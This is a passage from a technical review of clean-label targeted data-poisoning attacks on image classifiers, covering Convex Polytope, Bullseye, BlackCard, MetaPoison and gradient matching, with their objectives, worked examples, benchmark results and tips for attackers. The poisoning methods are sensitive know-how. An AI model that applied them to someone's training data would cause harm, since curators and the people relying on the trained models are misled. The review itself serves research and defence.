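| Poisons among the 500 pictures | Poisons the victim classifies as ships | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82% | 28% |
| 5 | 84% | 42.5% |
| 7 | 87% | 49.5% |
| 10 | 89% | 58% |

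They trace most failures to clean frog pictures in the victim's training set that lie close to the target. These pictures keep the target, and sometimes a few poisons, on the frog side of the boundary. Raising the bound on changes to the poisons from 25.5 to 76.5 left the success rate almost unchanged. Adding more poisons helps, although it barely improves how well they surround the target. The extra poisons seem to work by outnumbering the nearby frog pictures.

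Equal weights offer some protection here too. If the victim misclassifies the first poison in the earlier example, so that its lead is −0.4 instead of 0.2, the target's lead is still positive at 0.3 with equal weights. With a weight of 0.9 on that poison, it would be −0.31.

The guarantee also applies only to a linear classifier on fixed features, and end-to-end fine-tuning changes the features. When Zhu and colleagues surrounded the target only in the features that feed the last layer, almost every attack on a fine-tuned network failed. The attack never succeeded against ResNet50, even though ResNet50 was one of the surrogates. It worked best against the smaller ResNet18, which was not a surrogate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger network generalises well enough to tell the poisoned ships from the frog.

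Their remedy is to surround the target at several depths of the network at once. Features from earlier layers separate the classes less cleanly, so the target is easier to draw away from the other frogs, and each depth acts as another surrogate. This raised the success rate above 60% against all victims whose design matched a surrogate. Bullseye uses the same remedy. Success is still not guaranteed in this setting, because later training may leave the target outside the hull the attacker built.

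Both methods also work less well when the surrogates differ too much from the victim. GoogLeNet has an unusual design, and neither method transferred to it in end-to-end fine-tuning when the attacker had no surrogate of that kind. Zhu and colleagues found that their attack could still transfer when the surrogates and the victim's extractor had no training pictures in common. But when Aghakhani and colleagues repeated this test with both methods, each succeeded in only 20% to 25% of attempts, and Bullseye was hardly better than Convex Polytope. This fits the toy example, where a mismatch that subtracts 0.6 makes the attack fail even with a central target.

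Poisons made with only one surrogate rarely work on other networks. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, Bullseye's success rate falls from 85% with the victim's own extractor to 8.5% on two other designs. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the same poisons on a network with the surrogate's design but different weights, and the success rate was only 10%. The benchmark also uses a tighter bound than the original experiments, so having fewer surrogates may not fully explain its lower success rates.

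In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derive three conditions under which an attack built on a surrogate should transfer to the victim model. The victim has to be sensitive to small changes in its input, the surrogate's gradients have to point in similar directions to the victim's, and the surrogate's loss should not vary much with its training data. Simpler models usually meet the last condition better, so they tend to make better surrogates. The study's poisoning attacks lower overall accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks on a single target.

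### BlackCard

*Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Guo and Liu, 2020) introduces BlackCard, an attack that requires neither a collection of surrogates nor access to the victim's training pictures. The attacker only has to know what task the victim's network performs and which labels it uses.

The attacker takes one pre-trained model for the same task and trains a copy of it to give the target image t the adversarial class, which is easy because the attacker controls the copy and can label the target falsely. The attacker then alters a base image b by solving

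$$\min_x\; \|x-b\|^2 + \alpha\Big(|A(x)-1|^2 - \|f(x)-f(b)\|^2 + \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2\Big),$$

where A(x) is the copy's confidence in the adversarial class and f is the feature extractor of the original model. The first term keeps the poison looking like the base image. The other three, weighted by α, make the copy confident in the adversarial class while moving the poison's features away from those of the base image and towards those of the target. The copy then assigns the adversarial class because of the target's features, and Guo and Liu expect a victim who trains on the poison to learn the same association. They argue for this intuitively and do not prove it.

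On five of six datasets, a single poison succeeded in at least 98% of trials against a network with a different design. On the sixth, CIFAR-10, a single poison succeeded in 10.4% of trials and several poisons in 100%. These rates look far better than those of the polytope attacks, but the target was a plain black picture, the "black card" of the name. It belongs to none of the victim's classes, so the training set has no pictures of its true class to counteract the poisons, as clean frog pictures do when the target is a frog. Guo and Liu show successful examples with other targets but give no success rates for them and do not compare BlackCard with Convex Polytope.

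BlackCard can also fail badly if the attacker's model is much better than the victim's. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker's model had an accuracy of 92% and the victim's 74%, the victim's confidence in the adversarial class was only 0.15%. With the two models swapped, it was 98%. Guo and Liu explain that a weaker victim model may not learn the target's features from the poison. They therefore advise attackers to choose a mediocre model, assuming that victims will usually pick the best one available.

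## Steering a network that is trained from scratch

Feature collision and the polytope attacks start with a trained feature extractor, so the attacker can compute where the target image lies in feature space and adjust the poisons accordingly. A victim who trains from scratch has no such extractor when the poisons enter training. Huang and colleagues plotted the features of such a network as it learned and found that the classes were mixed together at first and separated only over many epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Because the poisons are part of that data, the resulting extractor has itself been trained on the altered dog images with their correct labels.

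A collision in a surrogate model helps little, because the victim's random starting weights will lead to a different feature space. This fits what Huang and colleagues found when they tried feature collision on networks trained from scratch: it had a 0% success rate.

In two attacks from 2020, the attacker calculates how each poison will change the network's weights when the victim trains on it, and ignores where the poison lies in feature space.

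### Looking two training steps ahead

Training a network on CIFAR-10 takes on the order of 100,000 small steps. In each step, the victim computes the gradient of the training loss and moves the weights a short way against it. In MetaPoison, the attack by Huang and colleagues, the attacker simulates just two of these steps on a surrogate and then corrects the poisons. Write G(θ, X_p) for the gradient of the training loss at weights θ, computed on the clean pictures and the poisons together, and J(θ) for the attacker's loss on the target. From the surrogate's current weights θ, the two steps lead to θ′ and then θ″:

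$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, G(\theta, X_p), \qquad \theta'' = \theta' - \alpha\, G(\theta', X_p),$$

$$X_p \leftarrow X_p - \beta\,\frac{\partial J(\theta'')}{\partial X_p}.$$

Here α is the size of a training step and β is the size of the correction. The last line computes the attacker's loss on the target after the two training steps and backpropagates it through both steps to the poisons' pixels.

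Suppose a toy model has one weight θ, one poison with a single pixel value p, and the training loss ½(θ − p)². With α = 0.1, each training step moves θ a tenth of the way towards p, so θ goes from 0 to 0.1p after one step and 0.19p after two. The attacker wants θ to be 1 and measures the loss ½(θ − 1)² after the second step. At p = 0, a small increase in p lowers this loss by about 0.19 times the increase, so the attacker raises p. This is the right direction, and the attacker can find it without knowing where training will end. In a real network, the same calculation gives a direction for every pixel value of every poison at once.

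Poisons tuned on a single surrogate fail against a freshly initialised network, so Huang and colleagues use 24 surrogates at different stages of training, from barely started to more than 20 epochs in. In each round, the attacker looks two training steps ahead from every surrogate, averages the 24 losses on the target, changes the poisons to lower the average, and clips any change that exceeds the perturbation bound. Each surrogate then trains for one more epoch on clean data. A surrogate that reaches the last epoch starts again from new random weights. After 60 rounds, the poisons have been tuned to work both early and late in training and from many different starting weights. Making 500 poisons this way took about six GPU-hours with a small six-layer network.

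Two training steps on the poisons push the network only weakly toward misclassifying the target. The attacker's loss in this method compares the network's score for the adversarial class with its highest score for any other class, and it drops below zero once the network gives the target the adversarial class. In a test with 5,000 altered frog images and a target airplane, the average loss across the surrogates fell from about 9 to about 4 and then levelled off, so two steps were never enough to flip the target on average. Victims that trained to the end on the same poisons did misclassify it, because the small pushes added up. The poisons kept getting more effective for up to 200 rounds, long after the loss on the surrogates had stopped falling, so an attacker cannot judge them by that loss alone.

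### Why a rough solution works on new networks

An exact solution would trace the attacker's loss back through all 100,000 training steps. Huang and colleagues look only a few steps ahead, and they defend this shortcut partly on numerical grounds. They cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the error it introduces shrinks exponentially with the number of steps included. But rounding errors grow with each step, so a very long look-ahead may distort the gradient more than it improves it.

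They also argue that an exact gradient fits only one training run, and the victim's run will differ. The attacker wants to lower the average loss over all the runs the victim might carry out. Rough gradients from many networks give a better estimate of how to do that than an exact gradient from one network.

The experiments most clearly support using many surrogates. The success rate rose with the number of surrogates until it levelled off at around 24. Restarting the surrogates from new random weights raised the success rate from 51% to 60% over 100 training runs, but chance could explain that gap. Looking ahead only one step gave clearly worse poisons, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve did slightly better. Two steps are therefore enough, but these results do not show that a longer look-ahead overfits when the surrogates are varied.

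### What MetaPoison achieved

Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison on three network designs, using altered dog images to target birds and altered frog images to target airplanes. At a budget of 1%, it succeeded in 40% to 90% of trials, depending on the design and the pair of classes. The success rate fell mostly between budgets of 1% and 0.1%, although a single altered dog image was occasionally enough to make a ResNet20 misclassify the target. In fine-tuning, which is an easier setting, MetaPoison reached a 100% success rate with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images.

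The researchers altered all 5,000 pictures of the base class and, for each budget, planted a random subset of them. In a separate test, 500 poisons drawn from such a set worked better than poisons optimised as a set of just 500. This helps an attacker who cannot be sure that every poison will end up in the victim's dataset, but the 1% results required making ten times as many poisons as were planted.

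In the fine-tuning test, MetaPoison's poisons lay nowhere near the target. When the network was trained from scratch, the plots show the poisons among pictures of the target's class in the earlier layers. They and the target crossed over to the base class only in the last layer before classification, and the poisons still lay on the side facing the target's class. Huang and colleagues infer that the poisons had taken on enough of the target's features to pull it along without colliding with it. Resemblance to the target may therefore still play a part, even though the objective has no term for it. The plots follow individual successful attacks with 50 poisons, so they only suggest how the attack works.

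Since the attacker's loss involves only the target and its desired label, the poisons can come from any class. Huang and colleagues altered 10% of the CIFAR-10 dataset, using pictures from all ten classes, and got target birds classified under a wrong label of their choice in 40% to 50% of trials. They also used altered pictures of the target's own class to push the target out of it. Spreading the poisons over several classes matters most for datasets with many classes. With 1,000 equal classes, altering every picture in one class changes only 0.1% of the dataset, which may not be enough.

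The researchers also tested the attack on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained a classifier on a customer's pictures without revealing the network design or training procedure. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with poisons made on ResNet20 and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. At a budget of 0.5%, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded. With only 20 models, each success adds five percentage points, so the test shows that the attack can work on such a service but is too small to show reliably how often.

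### Gradient matching

MetaPoison takes a lot of computation because each look-ahead step runs through the clean data as well as the poisons, for 24 networks in turn. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), several of whom had worked on MetaPoison, put the total at the equivalent of about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. They trained each of their victim networks for 40 epochs. Their own attack, gradient matching, needs only one trained surrogate and no simulated training.

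They start from the trivial attack of planting the target under the wrong label, which works because the mislabelled picture's gradient moves the weights towards the attacker's goal. A clean-label attacker can instead alter correctly labelled pictures until their combined gradient points the same way. Write g_t for the gradient of the loss on the target with the adversarial class as its label, and g_p for the sum of the poisons' gradients with their correct labels:

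$$g_t = \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\ \theta), \qquad g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta\, \mathcal{L}(x_i + \Delta_i,\, y_i;\ \theta).$$

Here Δ_i is the alteration to base image x_i. The attacker keeps the surrogate's weights θ fixed and chooses the alterations to minimise

$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Each gradient has one entry for every weight in the network, so the attack accounts for all the layers, whereas feature collision uses only the features that reach the last layer.

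Suppose a network has two weights, a target gradient of (3, 4) and a poison gradient of (4, 3). The dot product of the two gradients is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both have length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. If the clean pictures in the same batch contribute a gradient of (−3, −1), the dot product of that gradient with the target gradient is −9 − 4 = −13. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a step of size 0.01 on the clean pictures alone would raise the attacker's loss by about 0.13. With the poison included, the total gradient is (1, 2) and its dot product with the target gradient is 3 + 8 = 11. A step of the same size then lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.11, although the victim is only fitting correctly labelled pictures.

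Geiping and colleagues match only the direction of the gradients, not their length, because the length varies enormously during training and no fixed set of poisons could match it throughout. When they tried to match both by minimising the distance between the two gradients, the success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 91% to 61%. Minimising the distance worked better only for unusually thin networks, which have few channels per layer.

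To make the poisons, the attacker picks base images from the adversarial class and gives each a random alteration within the perturbation bound. The attacker then adjusts the pixels 250 times to reduce 𝓑, each time clipping any change larger than ε. The attacker runs this procedure eight times, starting from different random alterations, and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest 𝓑. The calculations use the poisons and the target but no other training pictures, so they are quick when the budget is small, and the attacker doesn't need to know exactly what else is in the dataset.

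Gradient matching is closely related to MetaPoison. One training step changes the attacker's loss by about −α times the dot product of the target gradient and the training gradient, so aligning the two gradients amounts to looking one step ahead while ignoring their lengths. The success of gradient matching is slightly puzzling, because looking only one step ahead worked worst in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The two attacks differ in too many other ways, including the restarts and the number of adjustments, to tell what makes up for the shorter look-ahead.

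### When aligned gradients are certain to work

Geiping and colleagues prove that a victim who trains normally can end up minimising the attacker's loss, provided the gradients stay aligned. The proof assumes that the attacker's loss cannot fall without limit and that its gradient changes smoothly: when the weights move by some distance, the gradient changes by at most L times that distance. If the victim takes a step of size α against the full training gradient g, then

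$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \alpha g) \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \;-\; \alpha\, g_t\cdot g \;+\; \alpha^2 L\,\|g\|^2 .$$

The second term on the right is the improvement the attacker would get if the target gradient stayed constant during the step. The third is the most that the change in that gradient can reduce that improvement. The attacker's loss must fall whenever αL‖g‖² is smaller than g_t·g. In the example with two weights, g is (1, 2), so ‖g‖² = 5. Since g_t·g = 11, the loss falls for any step with αL below 2.2. The largest step guaranteed to lower the loss shrinks as the angle between the gradients approaches 90 degrees, and as the training gradient becomes longer relative to the target gradient.

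If the victim's steps are always small enough in this sense, the attacker's loss falls at every step. If the cosine also stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onwards, the target gradient shrinks to zero. Training then approaches a stationary point of the attacker's loss, where no small change to the weights would lower it noticeably.

The assumption that the gradients stay aligned is by far the strongest, as Geiping and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker aligns them at one set of weights, the surrogate's, which the victim's network will almost certainly never have. The proof requires alignment at nearly all the weights that the victim's network passes through. If the alterations were unbounded, a poison could become a copy of the target, and the two gradients would agree exactly at any weights. With a small bound, alignment at other weights has to be checked by experiment.

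To check this, the researchers trained one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and one on clean data, and measured the cosine throughout training. It was positive for both networks in the first phase. It then turned negative for the clean network, meaning that ordinary training was working against the attacker, but stayed positive for the poisoned one. These values are averages over whole epochs, so the cosine may still have been negative at some steps for the poisoned network. The researchers also trained their victim networks on small random batches with momentum, which the proof does not cover. In addition, the attacker's loss can be high at a stationary point. The result explains how ordinary training on poisoned data can advance the attacker's goal, but it can't be used to predict whether a given attack will succeed.

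### Surviving random crops and flips

Most victims use data augmentation, randomly shifting, cropping or flipping each training picture every time they feed it to the network, so that the network doesn't memorise exact pixels. This can ruin a carefully tuned alteration, so Geiping and colleagues apply random shifts, crops and flips to the poisons while optimising them, and trace the gradient back through these operations to the original pixels.

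They measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a budget of 1% and ε = 16:

| Attacker optimises for augmentation | Victim uses augmentation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 100% |
| no | yes | 32.5% |
| yes | yes | 91.25% |

Each rate covers ten targets with eight victim networks per target. The standard errors are 12 percentage points for the middle row and 6 for the last, so the recovery is far larger than chance would produce. Geiping and colleagues found that this technique protects the poisons about as well as an ensemble of eight surrogates, with much less computation. The protection an ensemble gives may be why augmentation only modestly weakened MetaPoison, which uses 24 surrogates.

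### Comparisons on CIFAR-10

Geiping and colleagues compared gradient matching with MetaPoison and with the feature-collision and Bullseye objectives, which they substituted for the gradient cosine in their own optimisation procedure. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) later reported a similar comparison. In both studies the victims trained ResNet-18 from scratch with a poisoning budget of 1%.

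| Attack | Geiping and colleagues, ε = 16 | He and colleagues, ε = 16 | He and colleagues, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.25% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3.75% | 3.7% | 1% |
| MetaPoison | 42.5% | 42.5% | 28.1% |
| Gradient matching | 90% | 72.9% | 35.4% |

Gradient matching comes out ahead in every comparison, but at ε = 8 it leads MetaPoison by only about 7 points. Huang and colleagues had tuned MetaPoison for that bound plus a slight colour shift, so a comparison at ε = 16 without the shift does not show its best performance. At ε = 16, He and colleagues report a lower figure for gradient matching, which they attribute to training their victim models for 160 epochs instead of 40.

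Feature-space attacks can also succeed against a network trained from scratch. On a shallow six-layer network at ε = 32, Geiping and colleagues found that feature collision succeeded in 52.5% of trials and Bullseye in 78.75%, not far behind gradient matching at 86.25%. MetaPoison succeeded in only 35% of trials on that network, even at the tighter bound of 16, where it did better. An ε of 32 allows alterations four times the usual size, so a poison can probably carry enough of the target's appearance to resemble it even in an extractor the attacker has never seen. On the deeper ResNet-18 at ε = 16, this advantage almost disappeared.

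### ImageNet

Gradient matching was the first attack of this kind to work on networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacker can download a trained ImageNet network to use as the surrogate. Geiping and colleagues made the poisons for a ResNet-18 in under four GPU-hours, and estimate that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 GPU-days. In one of their attacks, altered pictures of Labrador retrievers made the network classify an otter as a Labrador. Other attacks paired less similar classes, using pictures of plungers to target a burrito and pictures of radiators to target an orange.

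With a budget of 0.05% and ε = 8, the attack succeeded in eight of ten trials (80%, with a standard error of about 13 points). The researchers trained only one victim for each of the ten targets because training on ImageNet is slow.

One class makes up about 0.1% of ImageNet. All the poisons come from the adversarial class, so a budget of 0.05% means altering roughly half of the dataset's Labradors, or about 640 pictures. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a budget of 1% means altering a tenth of the base class, or 500 pictures. Someone who leaves pictures on the web for a scraper to find would have to supply half of what the victim collects under "Labrador retriever", which is much harder than supplying one picture in 2,000 from the whole dataset. Huang and colleagues recommend that curators let no single source provide a large part of any one class, and the ImageNet figures are a good reason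 to follow that advice.

The attack can work even after some poisons are removed. Geiping and colleagues randomly removed half of the victim's training data, both clean pictures and poisons, and the attack still succeeded in all five ImageNet trials. When they removed 70%, it succeeded in three of five. When they also trained the surrogate on a random half of the data, it succeeded in four of five.

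They also tested Google Cloud AutoML on ImageNet, with a budget of 0.1% and ε = 32. They used one target, the otter, and trained the service's model on the poisoned data five times. "Labrador retriever" was among the model's five most likely answers every time, but it was the top answer, the usual definition of success, only once. The alterations were four times as large as in the main ImageNet experiment. Together with the MetaPoison test, this is evidence that poisons can carry over to an unknown commercial system but usually lose most of their strength.

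### Later refinements

Researchers have since changed how the attacker computes the poisons, which weights and base images the attacker uses, and how closely the gradients have to agree. Most of these variants are still based on gradient matching.

In 2021, Zheng and Li, in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, instead proposed a cheaper relative of MetaPoison. They first compute the small change in weights, δθ, that would make the surrogate more inclined to give the target the adversarial class. They then adjust the poisons' pixels x in the direction

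$$-\Big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x;\ \theta + \delta\theta) - \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x;\ \theta)\Big),$$

which makes the poisons fit the shifted weights better than the current ones. A victim who trains on them then has a reason to move the weights by δθ. The difference between two ordinary gradients stands in for the second derivatives that MetaPoison has to compute, and on larger networks this halves the computing time. For ResNet-20 with 500 poisons, one adjustment took 48 seconds per surrogate instead of 95.

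When the attacker knew the network design, Zheng and Li succeeded in 88 of 90 trials. This is a higher rate than gradient matching achieved, but the conditions were different. They first laid a 10% copy of the target over every base image, which can change a pixel value by up to 25 before optimisation begins. They also tested only three targets for each of three network designs, with ten training runs per target, so the 90 trials contain much repetition. They chose 10% because they found the 30% overlay of the Poison Frogs attack too conspicuous. They objected similarly to MetaPoison's colour shift, which had turned one of the dogs green.

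He and colleagues address the mismatch between the surrogate's weights and the victim's. Before computing the target gradient, they move the surrogate's weights a short distance in the direction that raises the attacker's loss fastest, then match the poisons to the gradient at this worse point. With a target gradient of (3, 4) and a distance of 0.05, the shift would be (0.03, 0.04). If the poisons work even for the least favourable weights nearby, they should depend less on the surrogate's original weights.

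This raised the success rate from 72.9% to 80.1% at ε = 16 and from 35.4% to 48.4% at ε = 8. With 50 repetitions each and standard errors of about 3 points, the gain at ε = 8 is well beyond chance, but the gain at ε = 16 is less certain. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the rate at ε = 8 rose from 62.1% to 86.8%. The theoretical argument has a gap, though, because a network that starts from other random weights usually ends up much farther than 0.05 from the surrogate. He and colleagues recognise that the argument also doesn't cover a network of another design, which has different weights altogether. The refinement still added about 5 points when the victim used the older VGG11 design, so it seems to help for reasons the argument doesn't capture.

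Starting from better base images also strengthens the attack. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* creates them with an image generator, steered weakly by the gradient-matching objective. The resulting pictures still show the right kind of object, but their gradients are already close to the desired direction. Ordinary gradient matching then needs to change them less, and the poisons are much more potent than those made from randomly chosen photographs. A final filtering step removes generated pictures that make poor poisons. The attacker here adds new pictures to the dataset instead of altering ones that the victim would have collected anyway.

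Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, return to the length of the gradients. Correctly labelled pictures tend to have short gradients, because the network already classifies them well. If the poison gradient in the earlier example shrank to a tenth of its length, (0.4, 0.3), its cosine with the target gradient would still be 0.96, so the cosine objective would score both poisons equally. But adding the shorter gradient to the clean gradient of (−3, −1) would give (−2.6, −0.7), whose product with the target gradient is −10.6, so training would still work against the attacker.

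Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the cosine distance by the squared distance between the gradients:

$$\mathcal{D} = \|g_p - g_t\|^2 \left(1 - \frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}\right).$$

The product is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 for the long poison gradient and 20.45 × 0.04 = 0.82 for the short one, so lengthening the short one now lowers the loss. Multiplying also avoids having to balance two quantities of very different size, since the squared distance alone often exceeds 10,000 on ResNet-18.

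Chen and colleagues designed this objective for objects photographed from many angles, but they also tested it on single target images with the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues. On ResNet-18 it succeeded in 52% of 100 trials, compared with 45% for plain gradient matching. When both methods used four surrogates, the rates were 61% and 55%. Seven points in 100 trials could be luck, but the success rate also rose on two network designs that the attacker had not used as surrogates, from 36% to 42% and from 8% to 20%. The squared distance without the cosine reached only 19% on ResNet-18, so matching the gradient's length helps only in combination with matching its direction. Chen and colleagues also tried retraining the surrogate on the current poisons during the optimisation. This had helped when the photographs varied, but for single images it lowered the success rate from 52% to 38%,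 and they did not establish why.

In 2026, researchers still treat the original gradient matching attack as a standard one. Han and colleagues used it, along with feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, to test a new defence. Xu and colleagues ran it against 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10 and found that its success rate varied widely from image to image.

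## How the victim's training set-up decides success

The success rates reported for these attacks are hard to compare because each research team chose its own networks, training routine and limits on the attacker. In the original comparison between feature collision and Convex Polytope, for example, feature collision had a penalty on pixel changes, while Convex Polytope had a fixed limit on them. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created both attacks, along with two backdoor attacks, in a common framework and then changed the training conditions to see which ones affected success. They used the results to design a benchmark, a fixed set of tests that researchers can run on any new attack.

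Each trial used one of ten pre-trained networks, a target image, a base class and base images, all picked at random. Each experiment had 100 trials, so the standard error of the success rate is at most 5 percentage points. The original papers used fewer trials, always with the same pre-trained networks.

Both starting points stayed close to the original experiments. For feature collision, the starting point was end-to-end fine-tuning of the small AlexNet with 50 overlaid poisons. For Convex Polytope, it was linear transfer learning on a ResNet-18, with five poisons among 500 pictures and a bound of 25.5.

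| Change to the original set-up | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Cropping and flipping, Adam optimiser | 42% | 37% |
| Cropping and flipping, SGD optimiser | 51% | 19% or 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% (no change) |
| Perturbation bound of 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Separate data for pre-training | 16% | 100% |
| Victim's network design unknown | 4% | 16% |

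### What each condition changes

Neither original experiment cropped or flipped pictures during pre-training, and both used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Image classifiers more often learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one step size for all weights. With cropping, flipping and SGD, feature collision's success rate fell to 51%. Convex Polytope's fell to 19% according to the paper's main text, or 12% according to its appendix.

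Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are much harder to poison. Their figures support this for Convex Polytope, which had a higher success rate with Adam (37%). Feature collision succeeded slightly more often with SGD than with Adam, so the optimiser does not explain that attack's drop in success. For gradient matching, He and colleagues found a small difference, with success in 80% of attempts when the victim used Adam and 73% with SGD.

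Cropping and flipping probably protect the victim by producing a better feature extractor. With cropping, flipping and SGD, the small AlexNet's test accuracy rose from 74% to 86%, and ResNet-18's rose from 87% to 95%. An extractor that separates the classes better is likely to leave the target farther from the decision boundary, which makes it harder for the poisons to get the target misclassified.

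When the victim trains from scratch, augmentation also distorts the poisons. An attacker can prepare for this by using augmentation too, but that can lower the success rate if the victim doesn't use it. Chen and colleagues tested gradient matching on photographs of a car from many angles. The attack succeeded 82% of the time when both the attacker and the victim used augmentation, but only 12% of the time when the attacker alone did. When the attacker didn't use it, the success rate was about 39% whether or not the victim did. Since most victims augment their data, attackers usually do better by preparing for it.

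The type of augmentation also matters. He et al. found that Mix-Up, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels, cut the success rate of gradient matching from 73% to 58%. Cut-Out, which blanks out part of each picture, raised it to 82%.

The victim's architecture made the largest difference to feature collision, whose success rate fell from 92% to 4% when a ResNet-18 replaced the small AlexNet. This fits Shafahi and colleagues' view that their attack relies on the limited size of the victim's network. ResNet-18 may be powerful enough to separate the poisons from the target.

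Feature collision did almost as badly under a perturbation bound of 8, which does not allow the 30% overlay. Convex Polytope's success rate fell by only 8 points although its bound shrank by two thirds, probably because no single poison has to be close to the target in feature space.

Next, Schwarzschild and colleagues removed the overlap between the pre-training and fine-tuning data by pre-training the extractor on CIFAR-100 and training the victim on CIFAR-10. Feature collision's success rate fell to 16%, and they suggest that proper transfer learning may be less vulnerable. But this test also replaced AlexNet with ResNet-18, and feature collision had succeeded only 4% of the time on a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-10. Convex Polytope's success rate, measured on a ResNet-18 both times, rose from 88% to 100%. These figures are no evidence that separating the data protects the victim. It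 may even help the attacker, because an extractor never trained to tell frogs from ships probably distinguishes them less cleanly.

Finally, neither attack reached a 20% success rate when the attacker made the poisons on one network design and the victim used another. For feature collision, the victim used a ResNet-18, and the success rate was 4%, the same as in the architecture test. The low rate may therefore be due more to ResNet-18's resistance to the attack than to the attacker not knowing which network the victim used.

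### Why a percentage does not settle the budget

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how much dataset size matters by increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000, while keeping the poison budget at 1% and the other conditions as in the original experiments.

| Poisons / training pictures | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46% | 100% |
| 50 / 5,000 | 63% | 88% |
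| 200 / 20,000 | 76% | 76% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78% | 26% |

Convex Polytope looks far better on the smallest dataset and far worse on the largest. One possible reason is the size of the last layer. ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so a last layer trained on 500 pictures can usually fit every label, including the poisons' labels. With 50,000 pictures, it may have to misclassify some, and the guarantee behind Convex Polytope fails once the classifier misclassifies a poison. The feature-collision victim trains all its layers, so it has far more weights to adjust.

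The benchmark's own ranking has the same problem. In its tests, Convex Polytope succeeds more often than feature collision with 25 poisons among 2,500 images (33% against 22%), but less often with 500 among 50,000 (4% against 18%).

If the dataset stays at 2,500 pictures and only the number of poisons grows, feature collision's success rate rises from 22% to 93% with 250 poisons, while Convex Polytope's reaches 49%. But using 250 poisons means poisoning every picture in the base class. To estimate how many pictures an attacker might control in practice, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 pictures, depending on the class.

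A percentage also doesn't show whether the poisons replace clean pictures or are added to them. Xu and colleagues point out that replacing is easier for the attacker, because it removes some of the clean data that would counteract the poisons. Most experiments on targeted attacks replace clean pictures, although someone who posts pictures online can normally only add to what the victim collects.

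### The benchmark and its scores

The benchmark fixes ε at 8 and uses the same random list of target and base images for every attack. Victims use SGD and train with cropping and flipping. In the CIFAR-10 transfer test, the victim takes a frozen feature extractor pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and trains a new last layer on 2,500 pictures, including 25 poisons. In the from-scratch test, the victim trains on all 50,000 pictures, including 500 poisons. The attacker always works with a ResNet-18. When the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, the victim is either VGG11 or the more compact MobileNetV2.

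A second set of tests uses TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes. For transfer learning, the extractor is trained on the first 100 classes and the new last layer on the other 100. The attacker alters 250 pictures and uses a VGG16. The table gives the results for the four attacks that need no trigger.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 transfer, known extractor | CIFAR-10 transfer, unknown | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet transfer, known extractor | TinyImageNet transfer, unknown | TinyImageNet from scratch |
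|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

The CIFAR-10 from-scratch column averages over three network designs, only one of which matches the attacker's. The paper's appendix gives lower rates for two attacks in the first column, 16% for feature collision and 24% for Convex Polytope, but the attacks rank in the same order. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues also keep an online leaderboard, which lists feature collision at 32% against unknown extractors on TinyImageNet. Both tables in the paper give 2%, so the 32% is probably a typo. As of June 2026, the leaderboard still had only the original six attacks. Researchers with newer methods have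 published their benchmark scores in their own papers.

Bullseye Polytope is by far the strongest attack on a known frozen extractor, but on CIFAR-10 it is barely better than the others when the extractor is unknown. The poisons may also contribute little to some of the lowest success rates. The two unknown CIFAR-10 victim models misclassify about 23% of ordinary test pictures. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a random target would get the attacker's chosen label about 2.5% of the time without any attack.

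When the victim trains from scratch on CIFAR-10, only gradient matching works to any extent. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye succeeds more often than gradient matching (44% against 32%), which is surprising because Bullseye relies on a fixed extractor. But the researchers ran only 25 trials, and the standard errors are about 10 and 9 points, so the order could be due to chance. In a similar test, Xu and colleagues attacked selected targets from one TinyImageNet class and altered a fifth as many pictures. Averaged over the groups they report, gradient matching succeeded in 67% of attempts and Bullseye in 62%. Han and colleagues got 30% for Bullseye in 20 trials with the benchmark's budget and bound.

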